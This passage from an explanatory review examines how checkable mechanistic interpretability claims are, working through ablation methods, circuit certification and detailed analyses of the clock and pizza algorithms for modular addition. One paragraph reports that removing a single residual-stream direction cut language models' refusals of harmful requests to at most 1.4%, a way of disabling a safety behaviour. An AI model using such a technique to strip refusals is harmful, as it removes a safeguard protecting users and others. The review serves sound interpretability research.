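# How far mechanistic interpretability claims can be checked, from toy-model circuits to complete feature coverage

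## What a mechanistic claim says, and what makes it easy or hard to check

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, and training then sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it does. Nobody writes down the method those weights carry out, so interpretability researchers try to recover it afterwards. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into three steps: breaking the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses.

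Mechanistic claims differ in checkability, meaning how easily and how conclusively someone other than the author can find out whether a claim is true. A researcher can check in minutes which method a tiny network uses for modular addition, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. No accepted test exists yet for the claim that a list of features covers everything a large language model computes.

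### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). An embedding table gives each token a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the network keeps for each position in the text. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads to the total, then adds the output of its multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

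Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at the current position against the keys there and at earlier positions, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number (a common choice replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

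All the intermediate numbers that arise on a given input are activations. Since the layers only add to the residual stream, its final value is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out (leaving aside a rescaling step) as:

final residual stream = embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

A researcher can therefore ask what happens without one term. But the terms are not independent, because later layers take the running total as input. Changing an early term therefore changes the later ones too.

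### Features, superposition and circuits

Neurons and attention heads are poor units for analysis. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads. Researchers have therefore turned to features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations. For example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if one fixed direction represented gender.

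The word "feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions, wrote with one of them in mind, and warned against committing to it too early. Any claim to have listed all of a model's features therefore depends on an unsettled definition.

The same work showed why counting features is hard. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network represented more than two by giving them directions that were not at right angles. The features then interfered with one another a little, but a nonlinear step filtered out much of the interference. Representing more features than there are dimensions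 is called superposition. If large models do it too, which is widely believed but not established, the size of a layer puts no useful limit on the number of features in it. Nobody knows the total number of features, so it can't be used to check whether a list of them is complete.

A circuit is a part of a network's computation that is hypothesised to carry out a particular behaviour. Formally, it is a subgraph of the network's full computational graph. Its nodes are attention heads, MLP layers or features, and its edges are the flow of information between them. One much-studied behaviour is indirect-object identification, which involves completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the name that appears only once.

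### Ablation

The basic experiment on a component is ablation: replace its activations and see what changes. It needs a score for the behaviour, for instance the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The effect of the component on an input is then:

effect = score in the normal run − score in the run with the component's activations replaced

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the component's output. Zero ablation uses zeros, which the component may never produce, so later layers may malfunction simply because their input is unusual. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, which keeps whatever the component contributes every time and removes only what varies. A head whose output hardly changes between inputs can therefore look essential under zero ablation and unimportant under mean ablation. Resampling ablation uses the component's output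 on another input. If that input is a sentence that repeats Mary's name instead of John's, the swap changes the information about which name is repeated and leaves most of the rest unchanged.

Researchers ablate a proposed circuit to test whether the behaviour depends on it. They also ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives, which tests whether the circuit is enough to produce it.

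### Four claims of rising ambition

Mechanistic claims come in very different strengths, even where the vocabulary is the same. In ascending order:

1. A component matters for a behaviour: "This attention head matters when GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John."
2. A circuit produces a behaviour: "These three heads produce GPT-2 small's answer to such sentences."
3. A network implements an algorithm: "This network performs modular addition by means of a Fourier transform."
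4. A dictionary is complete: "This list of features contains everything the language model computes with."

One experiment can establish that a component, such as an attention head, matters. A researcher downloads the model's weights, ablates the head on enough sentences to rule out luck, and sees the model's score fall. If the score doesn't fall, that is weaker evidence that the head doesn't matter, because other components can compensate for its loss. Barez and colleagues mention this as the hydra effect.

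A circuit claim often combines two claims that take different amounts of work to check: that at most *k* heads suffice, and that no smaller set does. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the work for both in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They took pairs of prompts with different right answers, copied the outputs of a few heads from one run into the other, and counted how often the model's answer followed the copied heads. The first claim requires finding only one set of heads that works. They certified 220 of 223 such claims in seven language models, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The second requires ruling out every smaller set. Ruling out all the individual heads in a model took about a thousand interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. Ruling out triples would take far more, because 336 heads form 56,280 pairs but more than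 six million triples.

The claim that a network implements an algorithm is stronger still, because it covers inputs that nobody has run and specifies the intermediate steps as well as the answer.

A claim that a dictionary of features is complete is easier to refute than to prove. A single feature that the model uses and the dictionary lacks is enough to refute it, but a long search that finds no such feature doesn't prove that none exists. Even a refutation can be disputed as long as "feature" has no agreed definition, because a defender of the dictionary can reply that the newly found item is a combination of existing entries or isn't a feature at all.

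Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold in *Evaluating Explanations* that evidence can falsify any explanatory theory but never prove it true. That seems right for large models, but it is too strong for very small ones, because a network is a finite mathematical object and some statements about such objects can be checked exhaustively or proved.

### What makes a claim cheap to check

Having few possible inputs does the most to make a mechanistic claim easy to check. The function XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, has four possible inputs, and a checker can run them all. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows some 10^47 different ten-token prompts. Even with full access to the weights, a checker can run only a sample of these, and small samples can mislead. He et al. tested the common practice of estimating a circuit's success rate from a batch of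 prompts. When the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, batches of 100 prompts wrongly indicated that the circuit met it 38% of the time, and batches of 2,000 did so 16% of the time.

A mechanistic claim is also easier to check when we know the function the model should compute. A program can generate unlimited correct answers for arithmetic, but no formula gives the right next word of an essay. This is one reason so much work on language models focuses on narrow tasks like the one about Mary and John.

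Claims are also harder to check exhaustively in larger networks. In GPT-2 small, He and colleagues could test all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads, but the model's 144 heads have about 2.2 × 10^43 subsets, which is too many to test.

The remaining conditions depend on the researchers, not the network. The hypothesis must specify which quantity is located where, precisely enough that a program can swap that quantity and compare the result with the prediction. "This head is an induction head" (a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever followed it) is not precise enough by itself. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a sceptic faced with such a sentence cannot distinguish a discovered mechanism from a story fitted to noise. It proposes setting a numerical threshold before the analysis begins, so that missing it clearly counts as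 failure and researchers cannot quietly weaken the claim.

People also have to agree on how to measure success, and at present they often do not. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared a large number of defensible ways to analyse one model on one task. Pairs of these analyses reached different conclusions about 73% of the time. The most common conclusion (41%) attributed the behaviour to a broad set of components in the early layers, and the second most common (28%) attributed it to a sparse set in the late layers. Even when the conclusions were reduced to two classes, 39.5% of pairs disagreed. Repeating one of these analyses exactly will therefore confirm its result but reveal little about the model.

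### Predicting the output and naming the mechanism

Many checks of an explanation measure its faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation reproduces the model's behaviour when run in place of the model. This is useful to know, but an explanation can be faithful without identifying the mechanism. For example, a table listing the right answer to every possible sum perfectly predicts the output of a perfect calculator but gives no information about how the calculator works.

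Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that many different explanations of one small network can pass the same test. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then checked every possible circuit inside it. Eighty-five circuits computed XOR without error when run on their own, and each could be read as a combination of logic gates in 536 ways on average. They also wrote down two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swapping activations between inputs had the same effect as swapping the algorithm's intermediate values. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

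There are so many circuits partly because the test is permissive. A circuit that can compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed may not be the one that computes it in the intact network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also argues that methods for finding circuits draw from a pool of circuits that differ in structure but are interchangeable in function. If so, this would explain many of the 85 circuits, but not how two different algorithms could both score perfectly.

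A checker needs a case in which two explanations predict different things to tell them apart. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form might stand for "doctor" or for "male", and no sentence from those data can show which, but a sentence about a male nurse could. Sometimes the checker has to look inside the network. He and colleagues built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs at a given delay follow the same probabilities. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can separate them, but recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

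Interventions also fall short of fully establishing a mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the refusal of harmful requests as an example. If a classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations, the information is present there, but the model may not use it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that shows an effect only under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new ways of tricking the model. In an intervention experiment on five language models, He and colleagues removed one direction from the residual stream, which cut refusals from between 65% and 91% of harmful requests to at most 1.4%. They concluded that refusal depends on one direction. Their evidence firmly supports their preregistered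 claim that there is a direction whose removal has this effect, but it leaves open whether other structures also contribute to refusal.

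## Modular addition: a claim that can be tested on every input

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. They concluded from its weights and activations that it does this using a Fourier transform. The network is small enough for a sceptic to run it on every possible input.

### The network and its inputs

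The network reads three tokens: a number *a*, a number *b* and an equals sign. Both numbers range from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800 pairs, and kept the rest for testing. The network has a single layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons, and its residual stream holds 128 values per position. At the equals sign it outputs 113 logits, one for each possible answer *c*.

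Training ran for 40,000 passes over those pairs, with weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero. The network memorised the training pairs early but did badly on the others. After roughly 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking, and the purpose of the study was to explain it.

Anyone with the weights can confirm in seconds that the trained network adds correctly by running it on every input. Its loss also shows this for the unseen pairs. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer, averaged over inputs. It was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ on the roughly 8,900 unseen pairs, compared with 4.73 for spreading the probability evenly over all 113 answers. A wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.69, because the right one then has a probability of at most one half. A single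 mistake would therefore have made the average more than 300 times larger than it was, so the network gets every unseen pair right.

A stored table of sums would pass the same test, though. The stronger claim is about the steps between input and answer.

### Addition as rotation

Adding *a* and *b* on a clock face with 113 positions means turning the hand by *a* positions and then by *b* more. The hand can also move *k* positions for every unit, where *k* is the frequency, so that each unit turns it by the angle w = 2πk/113. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network carries out the following steps for a few frequencies at once.

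1. The embedding turns *a* into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and *b* into cos(wb) and sin(wb).

2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For every candidate answer *c*, the output weights turn the hand back by *c* positions:

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

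4. The logit for *c* is the sum of these last cosines over the frequencies.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. For these angles, that happens only when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113, which means *c* is the right answer.

The first step is easy for the network because it has a separate learned vector for each of the 113 numbers, so it can store the values of any function of them, including sines and cosines. The third step is also easy, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) do not depend on the input and can be stored in the weights as constants. The second step is harder because it needs products of two quantities that both vary with the input, and multiplying by a fixed matrix cannot produce those. They have to come from attention, which multiplies values by weights that depend on the input, or from the MLP's nonlinear function, which in this network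 is the ReLU. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Nanda and colleagues named the procedure the Fourier multiplication algorithm. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), it later became known as the "clock", in contrast to the "pizza" algorithm that other researchers found in similar networks.

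### A case small enough to do by hand

With 7 in place of 113, take a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. At frequency 1 the angle w is 2π/7, about 51 degrees. The embedding supplies cos(3w) = −0.90, sin(3w) = 0.43, cos(5w) = −0.22 and sin(5w) = −0.97. The second step gives:

cos(8w) = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62

sin(8w) = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) ≈ 0.78

For the candidate c = 1, cos(w) is 0.62 and sin(w) is 0.78, so the score is 0.62² + 0.78², which is 1 apart from rounding. For c = 2, the same calculation gives (0.62)(−0.22) + (0.78)(0.97) ≈ 0.62. Repeating this calculation for every candidate and for frequencies 2 and 3 gives this table.

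| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each frequency alone gives the right answer the highest score, but two wrong answers score fairly close to it. Those two wrong answers differ from one frequency to another, so when the scores are added, only the right answer stands out.

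With 113 positions, a single frequency can give a wrong answer a score much closer to the right answer's. Frequency 14 gives a score of 0.998 to the answer 8 too high, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one position short of a full turn. But frequency 35 gives the same answer −0.990. The network in the study uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Their scores, added with equal weights, total 5 for the right answer and no more than about 2.6 for any wrong answer.

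Using all 56 distinct frequencies would separate the answers further, but the network doesn't need most of them. McCracken and colleagues proved that if each neuron handles one frequency and the frequencies are random, the number needed for a clear margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus. In networks they trained on moduli of very different sizes, the number of learned frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve.

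### Evidence from the weights alone

Nanda and colleagues published their code along with saved copies of the network, so an outsider can repeat each measurement. Two of the most informative measurements do not require running the network on any inputs.

A Fourier transform can rewrite any list of numbers as a sum of waves, so the test is how many waves the embedding needs. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six had noticeable strength in the embedding. Five of those six recur in later parts of the network, and Nanda and colleagues called them the key frequencies. To confirm that only six stand out in the embedding, a checker applies a standard library function to one matrix and plots 56 numbers. The plot rules out an embedding that gives each number an arbitrary label, as a memorising network might, because its strength would be spread over the whole range of frequencies. The plot doesn't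 show what the network does with its sines and cosines, since many other calculations could start from them.

The second measurement tests step 3. Two matrices connect the neurons to the logits with nothing nonlinear between them, so they multiply into a single table of 113 by 512 numbers that gives the effect of each neuron on each logit. If the algorithm is right, this table should contain only ten patterns, a cosine and a sine in *c* for each of the five key frequencies. The ten patterns reproduced the table with a residual under 0.55% of the table's norm (its overall size), so almost nothing else the neurons might compute can reach the output by this route.

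The residual stream also carries information around the MLP, a route that Nanda and colleagues treated as negligible. Ablating this route left the accuracy unchanged but raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ (mean ablation) or 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ (zero ablation). The loss rose three- or fourfold, so "negligible" is a judgement, but a reasonable one given that guessing gives a loss of 4.73.

### Comparing the formula with the network on every pair

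Each of the ten patterns corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron activations. If the network uses the proposed algorithm, the activation along each direction should be a multiple of cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)). There are only 12,769 input pairs, so a checker can compare the predicted and measured values on all of them. The predicted term explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance, depending on the direction.

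Along the cosine direction for frequency 35, the measured activation was about 40.7 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb). The identity in step 2 requires coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and these come close. The prediction would have failed if the direction had carried the waves for *a* and *b* separately, or a function of a − b, but such terms can account for at most about 7% of the variance in any of the ten directions.

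In the last comparison, Nanda and colleagues fitted the formula in step 4 to the network's output logits, with one adjustable coefficient per key frequency. The five coefficients explained 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million logits, which cover every input pair and every candidate answer. Replacing the network's logits with the formula's values reduced the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

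The improvement in loss is weak evidence about the mechanism, because any formula with a high enough peak at the right answer gets a low loss. The 95% is stronger evidence, because it also measures agreement on the scores of the wrong answers, which a table of sums could not predict. The better loss does show that the 5% the formula leaves out wasn't helping the network on unseen pairs.

### Single neurons and attention heads

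Most individual neurons specialise in one frequency, as might be expected when the algorithm keeps its frequencies apart until the final sum. Nanda and colleagues approximated each neuron's activation by a combination of cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb), sin(wb) and their products, all at one frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, this fit explained more than 85% of the variance. These neurons also act on the logits at their own frequency. For example, the 44 neurons of frequency 14 contribute only waves of frequency 14. Confirming this takes one run over all the inputs and a fit for each neuron. The result is evidence that the neurons themselves are organised by frequency, rather than the waves appearing only in the total.

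A single neuron is still a long way from computing a step of the algorithm. Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the first account of this network, give the approximate formula for one neuron of frequency 42. Writing cos *a* for cos(wa), and so on, it is:

109 − 39(cos a + cos b) − 76(sin a + sin b) + 36(cos a sin b + sin a cos b) − 10 cos a cos b + 38 sin a sin b

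The algorithm uses the term with coefficient 36, sin(w(a+b)), but not the larger term with coefficient 76. Terms like the larger one cancel when the output weights add the neurons' activations together, so the mechanism is spread across a group of neurons and would be hard to recognise in any one of them.

The weight that each attention head gives to *a* rather than *b* also follows a wave of a single frequency, which explains 98% to 99% of the variance. Two of the heads multiply this wave by values of the same frequency, which produces some of the products for step 2. The other two have nearly opposite attention patterns and nearly identical values, so their products cancel, and together they only amplify the key frequencies in the residual stream.

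### Ablations

The comparisons so far show that the network's activations match the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues then changed the activations and logits and measured the loss again to find out whether the network's answers depend on the matching parts.

| Change | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons by their one-frequency approximations | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) terms of the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
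| Keep only the ten directions of the neuron activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Removing everything outside the proposed mechanism doesn't hurt the network's performance, and in three of these tests it improves it slightly. The network does worse than guessing when the mechanism itself is removed. Nanda and colleagues also removed one frequency at a time from the logits. The loss rose markedly when they removed any of the five key frequencies, but not when they removed any of the other 51.

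Only a fixed matrix multiplication follows the neurons, and nothing follows the logits, so the usual concern about zero ablation, that it gives later layers unusual inputs, does not apply here.

The six rows are not fully independent. If the neuron-to-logit table consists almost entirely of ten patterns, then removing the ten matching directions must eliminate nearly everything the MLP contributes to the answer. The 5.27 therefore follows almost arithmetically from the 0.55% residual, and reproducing both confirms the same fact about the network twice. Each row also tests only one piece of the explanation. *Causal scrubbing* describes a way to test all the pieces of a hypothesis together and lists this analysis among its examples.

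### Restricted and excluded loss

A network could use the rotation algorithm for new pairs and still keep a memorised table for the pairs it was trained on. The table could not be detected from the loss on unseen pairs. Nanda and colleagues addressed this by turning two of their ablations into measures they could compute throughout training.

Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only a constant and the terms for cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do using the rotation algorithm alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies from the logits. Memorised answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing five should hardly affect them, but it should make the rotation algorithm perform much worse.

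Until about pass 1,400, the excluded loss fell together with the ordinary training loss, as expected if the network was memorising. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary losses on training and test pairs stayed flat, while the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was coming to depend on the key frequencies even for pairs it had already memorised. The test loss then dropped suddenly between passes 9,400 and 14,000, while the weights shrank sharply. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the jump in accuracy came from weight decay removing the memorised answers after the general mechanism had already formed.

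The algorithm was derived from the finished network alone, but it also explained thousands of earlier versions of that network, which strengthens the case for it somewhat. Checking this requires the copies saved during training as well as the final weights.

The researchers couldn't have used these measures to predict when the jump would come, because the measures depend on key frequencies that they could identify only after training. Nanda and Lieberum also point out that the excluded loss doesn't depend only on training data, because they used all the pairs to estimate the terms to be removed.

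### Other networks

An explanation of one network might hold only for its particular random starting weights. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different starting weights. Each used three or four key frequencies, which differed between networks (2, 9, 19 and 31 in one, 40, 44 and 53 in another). Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing all the others lowered it, as it had in the first network.

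They also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the share of pairs used in training, and concluded that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised had learned some version of the algorithm. The evidence for this broader claim is less consistent. In most of these networks, the cosine formula explained between 84% and 99% of the variance in the logits, but in one, trained on 80% of the pairs, it explained only 64%. The paper gives no figure below which a network would not count as having learned the algorithm, so the claim depends heavily on how loosely "some version of" is read.

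A sceptic can train new networks instead of relying on the published ones. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, trained 151 similar networks on addition modulo 59, taking 11 to 12 minutes each on a single consumer graphics card. Discovering the algorithm took far more work than checking it does. Nanda and colleagues mention significant manual effort, and name it as an obstacle to repeating the analysis on larger models.

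### How the MLP multiplies

Nanda and Lieberum were "pretty confident" that they had fully reverse-engineered the network, but they could not explain why the embedding contains a sixth frequency that the neurons do not use. They also did not know the purpose of a group of neurons that are tied to no particular frequency and are always active, so the ReLU has no effect on them.

The largest gap is in step 2. The two attention heads that form products do so at frequencies 35 and 52, which leaves the products at 14, 41 and 42 to the MLP. A ReLU can produce such a product approximately. Nanda and Lieberum give this example:

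ReLU(0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb)) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos(wa) + 0.695 cos(wb) + 0.43 cos(wa) cos(wb)

The algorithm needs the last term, and other neurons have to cancel the rest. This shows that ReLUs can be used to multiply. It doesn't explain why several hundred neurons with these particular weights add up to a clean cos(w(a+b)). Nanda and Lieberum called the details "highly convoluted".

The 2023 paper establishes which waves enter the MLP and which come out, but its evidence that the MLP turns one into the other is that it does so on all 12,769 pairs. That evidence is conclusive for this network, because there are no other inputs, but it only records the MLP's behaviour and doesn't explain how the MLP works. Yip and colleagues therefore describe the MLP in this analysis as a black box. In related transformers whose attention is constant, they interpret the MLP as approximating an integral. *On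 the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how neurons with evenly spread phases cancel one another's noise in two-layer networks without attention.

The gap would matter more with a larger modulus. The number of inputs grows with the square of the modulus, so a network that added modulo one million would have a trillion possible inputs. Running them all would take a lot of computation, and a checker could avoid this only by knowing why the MLP multiplies correctly.

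## Rival explanations of the same small networks

Perfect accuracy cannot show that a network uses the clock algorithm, because any correct method gives the same answers. The clock has to multiply terms in *a* by terms in *b*, which attention can do. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied what a network learns when attention can't do this multiplication. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. In Model A they held the attention weights constant, so that attention only added the vectors for the two numbers, while Model B had ordinary attention.

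Both models learned to add perfectly, and both arranged the numbers 0 to 58 in circles in their embeddings, as the clock algorithm requires. Zhong and colleagues nevertheless concluded that only Model B used the clock, and they named Model A's method the pizza algorithm.

### The pizza algorithm

Where the clock adds two angles, the pizza algorithm takes the point for *a* and the point for *b* on the circle and finds the midpoint between them. Two school identities give its position:

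cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2)

sin(wa) + sin(wb) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) sin(w(a+b)/2)

Halving both gives the midpoint:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre. The sum of the inputs determines which line, and their difference determines how far the midpoint is from the centre. Pairs with the same answer share a line, though their midpoints can fall on opposite sides of the centre. The lines for the 59 answers cut the disc into slices, which give the algorithm its name.

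The network still has to double the angle and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t (the two never differ by more than 0.17). Taking the size of the midpoint's horizontal coordinate minus the size of its vertical one gives:

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × ( |cos(w(a+b)/2)| − |sin(w(a+b)/2)| ) ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b))

The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. The last step is the clock's, and it produces the clock's formula with an extra factor in front:

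logit for *c* ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

No step multiplies one input by the other. A ReLU layer can easily compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues found a more complicated version of this circuit in a trained network.

With modulus 7 and frequency 1, the sums 4+4, 0+1, 3+5 and 2+6 all have the answer 1. The clock gives that answer a score of 1 in all four cases. The pizza gives it scores of 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22. The last score is low because 2 and 6 lie almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre.

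The extra factor contains *a* and *b* but not *c*, so at each frequency it scales all the candidates' scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. With an odd modulus, the factor is never exactly zero. Both algorithms would give identical answers on every possible input.

### Telling the two apart

The factor does affect how large the right answer's logit is. Zhong and colleagues measured this with a quantity they call distance irrelevance. They grouped the pairs by their difference *a* − *b*, computed the standard deviation of the right answer's logit within each group, averaged these values, and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference almost completely determines the logit, as in the pizza formula, and a value near 1 means it hardly matters. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

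A second test uses gradients, which measure how much a logit changes when each entry of an input vector changes slightly. Only the midpoint matters in the pizza algorithm, so a change to the vector for *a* has the same effect as the same change to the vector for *b*. The clock multiplies the two vectors together, so the effect of changing one depends on the other, and the gradients generally differ. The average similarity between the two gradients (gradient symmetricity) was 99.37% in Model A and 33.36% in Model B. Model A's high figure is evidence against the clock, but only weak evidence for the pizza, because constant attention treats the two inputs nearly alike whatever the later layers do. When gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance conflict, Zhong and colleagues rely on distance irrelevance.

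For the third test they reduced Model A's embedding to a single circle and compared each formula with all 205,379 logits, including those of wrong answers. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance on each of the three main circles, and the clock formula about 75%. Accuracy also became informative once they had reduced the networks to one circle. Model A then got only 32.8% of sums right and failed at particular differences between *a* and *b*, while Model B's errors did not depend on the difference.

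The 75% is a high score for the wrong formula. Both formulas contain the term cos(w(a+b−c)), so either will fit a network fairly well even if the network uses the other. The clock formula's 64% fit to one of Nanda and colleagues' networks therefore doesn't show which algorithm that network uses.

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with attention set at many levels between constant and ordinary. As the level rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher level. But only 34% of the one-layer networks had embeddings circular enough to count as either. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers did not explain these.

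Even the contrast between Models A and B is in dispute. For *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded two networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one of each kind, and examined the inputs to the MLP's neurons. If attention had already computed the angle of *a* + *b*, these inputs should form a circle. In both networks they formed a filled disc, as they would if attention had only added two points on a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same result with constant and with ordinary attention. The paper concludes that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

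Both sets of measurements could be right, because the strongest evidence for two algorithms comes from the logits and the evidence for one comes from earlier in the network. Two networks could start from the same sum of vectors and then process it differently. In that case, Model B would not be a clock in the strict sense. Its 0.85 would be evidence against the pizza formula, but not evidence that attention multiplies. Nanda and colleagues' network only partly fits the strict description, since its attention heads form products at just two of the five key frequencies.

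### Networks that combine permutations

A similar dispute arose over permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of items. Five items have 120 permutations, and applying two in a row has the same effect as applying a single one. Mathematicians call this system the group S₅. The numbers 0 to 112 also form a group under addition modulo 113, so one explanation might cover both.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained a network with one hidden layer to combine two permutations, *a* and *b*, and used representation theory to explain how it does so. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate answer *c*. The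 candidate's logit is the trace of that product, the sum of its diagonal entries. For the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock is a special case.

They offered four kinds of evidence from their main network:

- Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. One is a single number that records whether a permutation is even or odd, and the other, the "standard" representation, uses 4-by-4 matrices.
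- The embeddings contained almost nothing except these two representations.
- A change of basis recovered the matrices for the combined permutation from the hidden neurons, with a squared error below 10⁻⁸ for the standard representation.
- Ablating the standard matrices for the combined permutation raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing (4.79). Ablating the matrices for *a* and *b* separately made no difference.

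Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. The 24 permutations that leave item 1 in place form a subgroup, which is a smaller group inside S₅. The 24 that move item 1 to position 3 are one of its cosets, and its five cosets divide all 120 permutations by where item 1 goes.

Suppose a network has to detect whether two permutations in succession take item 1 to position 5. The first takes item 1 to some position *m*, and the second takes whatever is in some position *n* to position 5, so item 1 ends up there exactly when *m* = *n*. To test this, the network can assign the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions and subtract the number for *n* from the number for *m*. The difference is zero only when the positions match. A ReLU also outputs zero when the difference is negative, so a second neuron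 has to subtract in the opposite order to detect those cases. With five items and five positions, 25 such checks identify the combined permutation without any matrix multiplication.

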